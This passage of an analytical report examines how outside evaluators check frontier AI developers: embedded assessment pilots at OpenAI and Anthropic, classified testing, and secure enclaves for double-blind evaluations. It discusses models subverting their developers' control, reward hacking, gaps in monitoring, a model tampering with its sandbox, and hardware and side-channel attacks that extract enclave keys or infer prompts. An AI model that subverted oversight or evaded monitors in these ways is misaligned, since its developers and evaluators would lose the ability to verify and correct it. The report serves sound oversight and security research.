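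A visiting tester also has to find out what a reassuring percentage leaves out, and often the quickest way is to ask the person who calculated it. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began.

### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should answer before an embedded assessment begins, and recommend an answer to each.

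| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Any part of the developer's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
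| When do they come? | By arrangement, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set person, a senior safety employee, the board, or government | The safety employee, then the board or another oversight body |

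The recommendation on information is the most demanding. The developer would have to give evaluators any relevant information they asked for, or tell them its specific reason for refusing. This reverses the usual position, in which an outsider has to justify each request.

Charnock and colleagues also want continuous access, which goes well beyond the two early visits, because a developer may change its monitors or give its agents new tools a week after the inspectors leave. They acknowledge that qualified evaluators are scarce and that people who work beside a company's staff for a long time may lose some independence. Where continuous access isn't feasible, they would accept repeated visits as a stopgap.

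Their case rests largely on two short pilots and on comparisons with industries such as banking and nuclear power. Some of their proposals had not been tried. For example, they knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the security controls on internal agents. They expect developers to be reluctant because a description of those controls would help an attacker.

### The pledges and the conditions

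In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. An outside review team would have ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access.

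The phrase is vague because employees of the same company, including new sales recruits, can have access to very different things. Charnock and colleagues give it a more useful meaning by specifying senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments.

The evaluators had conditions of their own. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might not amount to much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence about a model. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors:

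- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

An assessor needs different material for each claim. The first requires training records, and the third requires logs of what the model did inside the company. The third claim covers every occasion, so one counterexample refutes it, while a clean sample only makes it more likely. If an assessor reads 3,000 randomly chosen logs and finds no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that ran a million internal tasks would have attempted subversion about 1,000 times.

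### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

| Partner | Announced size | What it examines |
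|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer, in training, tests and internal use |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| METR | One training run in the first phase | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
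| Goodfire | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals, to monitor and debug training |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. METR can sample saved versions of the model from the training run, along with records of the model's behaviour and of what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own experiments within the run. OpenAI and METR also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

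Assessors work in what OpenAI calls a secure, on-site environment. They get access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, according to its announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI gives each assessor the ones it judges necessary for the evaluation.

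Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms more clearly. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past runs, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers its models safe. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and supplies their devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see how its access was limited.

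Transluce said that this was not "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

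The pilot involves far more working time than anything before it. Six people working for four months is roughly 500 working days, compared with about 15 for METR's visit to Anthropic. But that time is useful only if the visitors can access the material they need to answer their questions.

### One part of one model's training

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described work across training, evaluations and internal deployment, under "scoped rules of access". Its four areas matched the four claims about subversion. For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant data, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them.

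In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

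The two statements could both be true, since Chen was defending the initial access and Meinke was describing the full scope as OpenAI now understood it. OpenAI may have meant to begin with one part of one model's training and add more later. If so, the dispute is about whether it had committed to the rest. Without the signed agreement, an outsider can't tell who has read it correctly.

The four claims would still be hard to assess within such a narrow scope. Records from one part of a model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether another part did, or what the model later did when OpenAI's staff used it. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*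 (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks on 5 December.

Anthropic's programme is harder to judge. Amodei's pledge was more specific than Altman's and promised a continuing presence, whereas OpenAI's pilot has fixed periods. But the best-documented visit to Anthropic is still METR's, which took place six months before the pledge and covered part of one monitoring system, so it gives little idea of what Anthropic will refuse to show a team that stays on site.

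### Taking the model to the evaluator

Some tests cannot be sent to the developer. The NNSA's questions for Anthropic's models drew on classified knowledge, which Anthropic's ordinary servers could not lawfully hold, so the model was run in the agency's top-secret environment.

For this kind of test, someone has to load a copy of the model onto machines inside the classified network, which has no ordinary connection to the internet. The testers' prompts and the model's answers stay on that network, so the developer can't watch the test through its usual logs. Its staff can't study the questions unless they have clearance and a reason to see them.

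The developer gives up some control over the weights in return. RAND's warning about additional, less secure copies applies, although a top-secret network may well be better protected than the developer's own network. The copy also becomes outdated. If a developer releases a new model every few months and each transfer takes weeks to approve, the agency may spend much of its time testing a model most customers no longer use.

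Moving a frontier model to a weapons laboratory has since become more common. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three national laboratories. The purpose was research, so the agreement shows only that such a transfer is feasible.

Getting a useful finding back out is harder. If the testers discover that a model explains a secret step in building a weapon, they may not be able to tell the developer which step. The NNSA worked around this with a shareable list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build its classifier. Anthropic has to trust that the list covers the right dangers, because the evidence for each item stays inside the agency.

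The classifier's test result, 94.8% of weapons prompts caught and no false alarms, is also less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic gave the overall accuracy as about 96%. Since all of the errors were missed weapons prompts, the share of weapons prompts in the test must have been about

$$\frac{1-0.96}{1-0.948} \approx 0.77.$$

That leaves only 70 or 80 harmless prompts out of about 300. By the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 logs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as roughly 4%. At that rate, the classifier would raise about 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. It is not very surprising, then, that Anthropic later saw false alarms on real traffic.

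### What the host can choose and what it can watch

On-site work still requires trust, even though the visitor sees the real systems and nothing leaves the building. The host chooses which systems to open and can see what the visitor looks for.

The host's choice matters a great deal when the visitor can examine only a sample. Suppose a training run has 20 stages and two of them reward bad behaviour. If an assessor picks five stages at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

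$$1-\frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} \approx 45\%.$$

If the developer picks the five stages and knows where the trouble is, the chance can fall to zero. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer asked for a few good examples may pick the parts of the run that went smoothly. Letting the assessor draw the sample removes this problem if the list it draws from is complete, but the missing transcripts at OpenAI show that even an honest host may not have a complete list.

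Perhaps the best reason to send visitors is that they can check one source against another. A policy document may state that monitors read all agent traffic, while an engineer remembers an exception and a quick test confirms it. But people may speak less freely when an outsider is in the room. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. The three are in dispute with their former employer, so their account calls for some caution. Still, assessors do depend on technical contacts to tell them which records to ask for.

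Unannounced visits, which inspectors of food factories and nuclear sites use, would make it harder for a developer to prepare a flattering account of its work. Charnock and colleagues think such visits would be burdensome for an AI company, which may need time to vet the visitors and set up their devices. An assessor with a permanent desk at the company gets much of the same benefit, since the developer can't keep up appearances for months.

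The log that protects the developer from a dishonest assessor also records the assessor's methods. If the log shows that an assessor has spent two days on one monitoring rule, the developer can guess what the assessor suspects and may fix that rule before anyone tests it. That is good if the rule was the only fault, but if the assessor was using it to judge the whole system, the score will now be too high. The developer could have a separate security team hold the log and open it only to investigate a suspected leak, although that team also works for the developer.

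### Who must be trusted in each direction

When the evaluator goes to the developer, the developer relies on the visitors not to pass its methods to a competitor. It has a good chance of catching a visitor who copies a file, but almost no chance of catching one who passes on an idea from memory. The evaluator relies on the developer to open the relevant systems, keep complete records, let staff speak honestly and not interfere with the tests. It may catch a false account if it finds inconsistencies between documents, what employees say and how the live system behaves. Otherwise, the falsehood may be discovered only through a whistleblower or an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

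When the developer sends the model to the evaluator, it relies on the evaluator to guard the weights and use them only for the agreed tests. If a cloud company runs the network, as AWS does for American intelligence agencies, the developer relies on that company too. A government could copy the model for another purpose without leaving any record that the developer can see, and the developer would have to hope that someone inside reported it.

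The evaluator relies on the developer to deliver the same model that customers use. It can partly check this by sending harmless prompts to both the delivered model and the public one and comparing the answers, or the token probabilities if the public interface shows them. This check would not detect changes that affect only the model's answers about weapons.

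## Secure enclaves: testing a model neither side can copy

An on-site evaluation leaves one side's secrets on machines that the other side can normally read. A secure enclave is meant to keep those secrets private. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory to keep the machine's operator from reading it, and signs a statement of which software is running inside. A developer can then load its weights, and an evaluator can load its questions, into the same enclave without either seeing the other's material. This would protect both $P_M$ and $P_E$ in the notation of the mutual privacy problem.

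### From the chip to the signed report

Before sending secret questions to an enclave on someone else's machine, an evaluator will want to know who could read them there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Double Blind Evals* by starting with the chip and working up.

Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each processor that supports enclaves. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key. A signature that passes the check came from a genuine chip, unless the secrets have leaked or the manufacturer has mishandled the keys it uses to sign certificates.

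Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything the enclave writes to disk.

But that software has to decrypt the questions to use them, and if it sends a copy to the operator, the encryption has not protected them. So the evaluator needs to know exactly which software is running. The enclave identifies its software by measuring it, which means computing a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash.

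Software starts in layers: the firmware, then the core of the operating system, and eventually the application. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. A common way to combine the hashes is

$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(L_k)),$$

where $L_k$ is the $k$-th layer, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end. Each measurement depends on all the layers before it, so altering one line of the operating system changes every measurement from that point on.

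The chip signs the measurements in an attestation report. Before sending anything, the evaluator checks that:

- the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate;
- the report contains a random number, called a nonce, that the evaluator has only just supplied;
- the chip's firmware is no older than the oldest version the evaluator accepts;
- every measurement matches the value expected for the software the evaluator has agreed to.

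Without the nonce, an operator could change the software and then present a report from before the change. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and the evaluator encrypts its questions with that key. Otherwise, an operator could show a genuine enclave's report and receive the questions on a different machine.

The evaluator also has to know what the measurements should be. If the operator supplies them, a match proves only that the enclave is running the software the operator named. Reproducible builds solve this. Building a program twice from the same source code often produces slightly different files, because the process adds details such as the time. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone who starts from the public source gets an identical file with the same hash. The evaluator can rebuild the software itself or rely on someone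 it trusts to do so, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

The lowest layers can't be rebuilt this way, because Intel and AMD keep that code secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider this tolerable because the evaluator already relies on the manufacturer for the signature, and because the code is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use it to single out one victim.

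A developer can make the same checks before it releases its weights. It sends the weights encrypted and hands over the key only if the report matches. The security company Opaque has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that would tie weights to approved hardware in a similar way. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

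Trask, Messing and colleagues say this protection comes close to guaranteeing that no one can read the data or run different software unnoticed unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), is less confident. It considers the technology useful as extra protection but not enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack.

### Two users of one machine

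These measures protect a customer from the machine's owner. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Encrypted memory can't do that, because both customers' secrets are in the same memory and the software there can read both.

The standard example of this situation in computer science is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much either owns. With an enclave, they can agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each person checks the attestation report, then sends a number. They don't have to trust each other, because each has read the program and knows what it will reveal.

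The solution depends on the developer and the evaluator both reading all the code, which companies often won't allow. The developer's inference code, the program that runs the model, contains trade secrets about the model's design. The evaluator's code may show how it marks the answers. If each side hides its code, the evaluator can't tell whether the developer's program will copy the questions and send them out, and the developer has the same worry about its weights.

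Trask, Messing and colleagues get round this by breaking the code into pieces too simple to be secret. A model's design may be valuable, but the program that runs it consists largely of ordinary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two lists of numbers. The two sides can agree on a list of operations that cannot send data out. The developer then blacks out the secret parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only operations on the list. The evaluator still can't read how the model works, but it knows that the hidden code can't send the evaluator's questions anywhere.

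This check covers where data can go, but not whether the hidden code is running the right model. A developer could load a better-behaved version than the one it sells, and the enclave would test that version instead. To catch the switch, someone has to compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights that customers use, which is possible only if there is also proof of what the public service is running.

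The result can also leak the model. If the evaluator's program could return anything, it could return the weights, so the two sides have to agree on the form of the result and who receives it, as well as on the code.

### A double-blind evaluation in seven steps

OpenMined's PySyft, an open-source program, manages the submissions and approvals. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* runs as follows.

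1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented machine, and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its material, such as a dummy model or invented questions, for the other to use while writing its code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
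5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side receives the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code, sends the result to whichever side they chose, and shuts down.

The fourth step resembles the use of made-up data in the Dailymotion pilot. But Dailymotion ran the program on its own server, so it could have altered the program or the records. Here both sides have to approve the code, and neither can change it afterwards without changing the measurements.

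### A trial with nothing to hide

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an AMD processor with Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection.

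In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on what to run. With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test and get a result. Moving the material into the enclave, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The participants spent the rest discussing and approving five questions for a public model, so a longer test with real secrets would presumably need much more discussion.

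The participants found the technical detail hard to understand and wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. The trial also left the model's design visible to the researcher, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model.

### An audit that customers can check

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design meant to make an audit's result useful to people who took no part in it. An enclave tests the model and publishes a signed record in a public log, tying the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. Later, the developer serves its customers from an enclave that starts only if its model's hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

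That would fix a weakness of structured access, which is that evaluators have to trust the developer to give the public the same model they tested. But the developer would have to run its whole public service in enclaves.

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro, an enclave system without graphics processors. They tested Llama 3.1, a public model with eight billion parameters, which they compressed to four bits per parameter to make it fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. They then compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups.

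| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | \$0.38 | 1.84 | \$5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | \$0.19 | 2.04 | \$2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | \$0.38 | 3.54 | \$3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, uncompressed model | \$0.89 | 202 | \$0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the graphics processor. A test of 500 questions with 200-token answers would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the graphics processor. Most of the slowdown comes from running a language model without a graphics processor. On the same four cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10%, although it doubled the price per token because it needed a larger machine.

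Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but the prices they list work out to about 48 times. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for an ordinary four-core machine without an enclave. They expect an enclave with a suitable graphics processor to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

The scores also suggest that the enclave itself did not reduce accuracy. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance. Compression probably explains part of the drop from 58.9%. An auditor who had to compress a model to fit it into an enclave would be testing a slightly different model from the one on sale. However, the design includes a signed record of the compression, so others can see which original the compressed model came from.

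### The Gemini pilot

The 2026 pilot was the first to involve material that both sides wanted to keep secret. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

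The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights in. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them in, decrypted the answers when they came out, and had its own staff judge them. Google never saw the prompts or the answers, and AVERI never saw the weights.

The pilot showed that two organisations would put real secrets into the same enclave. Outsiders cannot learn from it how safe the model is, because nobody published a score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. An example quoted in such a report to explain a failure could reveal the prompt that the enclave had protected. The two sides also accepted some gaps in the protection, including Google code that AVERI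 could not inspect.

Trask, Messing and colleagues say that running a model in an enclave slows it by under 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article about its H100 chip and report no measurement of their own. The figure is plausible for ordinary use. Later tests of other models on Nvidia chips found slowdowns of 6.7% and 11.1%, which would add little to the cost of an evaluation.

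They also speculate that enclaves could help contain a model during a cybersecurity test. If the model tampered with its sandbox or the software testing it, the measurements would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the enclave they describe measures each layer only as it loads, so it would need continuous measurement to detect later changes.

### Reading the internals without taking them away

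The pilot was double-blind but black-box, because AVERI saw only Gemini's answers. Some evaluators also want to read a model's activations, but that makes it harder to keep the weights secret, because activations can reveal them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes letting evaluators analyse a model's internals inside an enclave and take away only limited results. The proposal adds two parts to an ordinary enclave. A standard interface would pass signals from inside the model, but not its parameters, to the evaluator's program, and a controlled exit would limit what leaves the enclave.

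What leaves the enclave matters because activations are bulky and revealing. If one layer produces 8,192 two-byte numbers for each token, a million tokens of transcripts would produce about 16 gigabytes of activations from that layer alone. The developer could reasonably worry about letting that much data out. If the evaluator instead ran its lie detector inside the enclave and took out only a one-byte score for each of 3,000 transcripts, three kilobytes would leave, and it would be hard to rebuild a large model from that.

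According to the proposal, the underlying enclaves are ready for production use, but the interface for evaluators is a concrete design that someone still has to build and test. The claim that the exit would hold against a determined evaluator therefore rests on analysis rather than testing. The proposal also analyzes the remaining risks and describes three ways to set up a facility, each of which distributes trust differently among the parties.

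*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a simpler version of the idea, tried by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and read its activations with vLLM-Lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. It also demonstrated controls on what an evaluator could access. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer had to risk a secret.

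The enclave slowed ordinary use of GLM-5.1 by 6.7%, but with the tool attached the slowdown was 33.4%. The enclave encrypts the link between the main processor and the graphics processors, which makes each message a little slower, and the tool requires many more messages. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions from the main processor. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. But the tool runs a small piece of code at each layer to copy out the activations, and a replay skips that code, so the software has to turn the recording off and send every instruction separately.

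The percentages understate the slowdown, because turning off the recording makes tasks slower even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave, almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma think some of this slowdown could be avoided if the software turned off the recording only for the layers the evaluator is reading. The lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the evaluator might often need to read only one layer.

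### The same protection for a user's prompts

An enclave can also protect the woman who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about her medicine. The pharmacy's application would request an attestation report from the classifier vendor, check it, and encrypt her message so that only the software inside the enclave could read it. The classifier would return a category and discard the text. The pharmacy could then partly check a promise of zero data retention, because the approved software would contain no instruction to save messages.

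Apple already runs a service of this kind for its own AI features. iPhones do some tasks themselves and send harder ones to servers Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. The original requirements in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* include using personal data only to answer the request, keeping none of it afterwards, and hiding it even from Apple's staff during processing. A passage quoted by Gruber (2024) explains that the servers also have no remote login or debugging tools, so an engineer can't log in and look at the data.

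Apple publishes every version of the software it puts into service and records each one in a log that it can add to but not alter without detection. An iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software recorded in that log. Willison (2024), a software developer, found this the most impressive part of the design because it addresses the risk that a later code change will quietly remove the protection.

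Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged the design far better than many others but noted a limit on Apple's promise that its servers keep nothing from a message after answering it. The promise holds only while Apple uses the servers to run models and not to train them, because training a model on a message leaves a lasting change in the model.

In June 2026, Apple introduced a version of Siri built on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the service now also runs on Google's cloud under the same requirements, using enclaves from Intel and Nvidia and a Google security chip. An iPhone can check the servers without human help because every request goes to the same published software, whereas in the double-blind pilot AVERI and Google had to negotiate over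 code for a single test.

AI developers have been slower to offer this to their customers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* set out design principles in 2025, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, the use of enclaves to answer prompts. Smaller providers already sell it, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes what went wrong at two of them that month.

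One of them is Phala, which sells only private inference. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to AI providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. It had been sending Phala at least 40 billion tokens a day, and it sent none after 11 November. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. Miller thinks the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

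NEAR AI was using an enclave, but the software inside it had a flaw. One function could run code sent from outside, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached the function through a second flaw and ran malicious code. Attestation could not have prevented this, because the enclave was running exactly the software it reported. Volunteers reviewing the software had noticed the missing password in August, but not that the function could run code or that an outsider could reach it.

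For a safety monitor, an enclave might also ease the dispute over retention. The provider could store conversations encrypted under a key that only the approved monitoring software can use, and the software could search them for patterns and release only an alert. This would not be zero retention, because the conversations would still be stored and a flaw in the software could expose them.

### Many chips and much paperwork

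The Gemini pilot used a small model that fitted on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would need at least 13 chips like the pilot's. The eight larger chips in Pour Demain's trial could hold 744 billion parameters, but the biggest models need more than one machine even without enclaves. In tests of *vLLM-Lens*, for example, the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 ran on 16 chips in four machines.

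When a model is spread over several machines, the evaluator has to check an attestation report for each, and the machines have to encrypt all traffic between them. Trask, Messing and colleagues name this as their next milestone. The 2024 pilot's report warns that even with encryption, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design. For AI chips without built-in enclave support, Anthropic describes an alternative in which an enclave on the main processor passes the work to the AI chip.

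Trask, Messing and colleagues consider the human work a bigger obstacle than the computing. Lawyers have to draft agreements, and engineers on each side have to review the other's code. Suppose an evaluation uses \$2,000 of computing, and an enclave adds 5%, or \$100, plus 80 hours of work by lawyers and engineers at \$200 an hour, or \$16,000. Making the enclave faster would hardly affect $S$, the cost of safeguards, legal work and delay.

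Using code that both sides can inspect creates extra work. Google would have had to rewrite all of Gemini's inference code using only operations from public libraries to put it through the check, and the partners judged this too large a job for the pilot. OpenMined also describes more mundane difficulties that academic research has tended to overlook, such as how two organisations can work together when they update their software at different times.

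Reusing this work should reduce the cost of each evaluation. If the 80 hours produced a standard agreement and reviewed code that served for 20 evaluations, each evaluation's share would be four hours, or \$800. But developers change their inference code often, and every change alters the measurements, so someone on the evaluator's side has to review each new version before the next test.

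## What enclaves still leave to trust

The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI came from a wrong setting and a software flaw. Even without such mistakes, an enclave makes trust unnecessary only if no one can extract the chip's secrets, the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude, the results reveal nothing private, and the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

### The chip keeps its secrets

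In autumn 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on enclaves. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine, so the attacker has to open the server. The first, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It used hardware that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from both Intel and AMD servers. WireTap recovered the secret key that an Intel chip uses to sign attestation reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers took that key from a machine in "fully trusted status". Their equipment cost under \$1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

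Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The third attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5, which the latest servers use (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* how they built the equipment from second-hand parts for under \$1,000, when earlier work had put the cost at about \$170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a machine with Intel's TDX, the enclave technology that the Gemini pilot used. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running the work on a machine with no protection.

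An attacker who owns a single vulnerable server can extract its key at home and use it to sign a report for an ordinary computer, without touching the machine the evaluator thinks it is using. If the evaluator accepts the report, it will send its questions to the ordinary computer.

The three attacks exploit the same weakness. When one of these chips writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, it produces the same encrypted result, and an attacker can use the repetition to recover secrets. Intel's older consumer chips avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and a large server needs up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair current chips with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

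Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never supposed to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these attacks are out of scope. AMD announced that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves should protect against. Intel's own material is not entirely consistent, since Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against simple physical attacks such as memory probing among TDX's objectives. A company can also fix a problem it calls out of scope, as AMD did when it released updates for another attack that needs physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026).

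Other attacks from 2026 need only software. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a cloud operator can infer a user's prompts inside Intel TDX without decrypting anything. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program on the main processor looks up each token in a table, and the pattern of lookups reveals the words. Encryption on the graphics processor doesn't help, because the leak happens before the prompt gets there. An evaluator's secret questions are prompts too, so a hostile operator could try this on a double-blind evaluation. Intel's threat model also excludes this kind of leak. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a replacement for the lookup program that hides the pattern, and found the slowdown acceptable.

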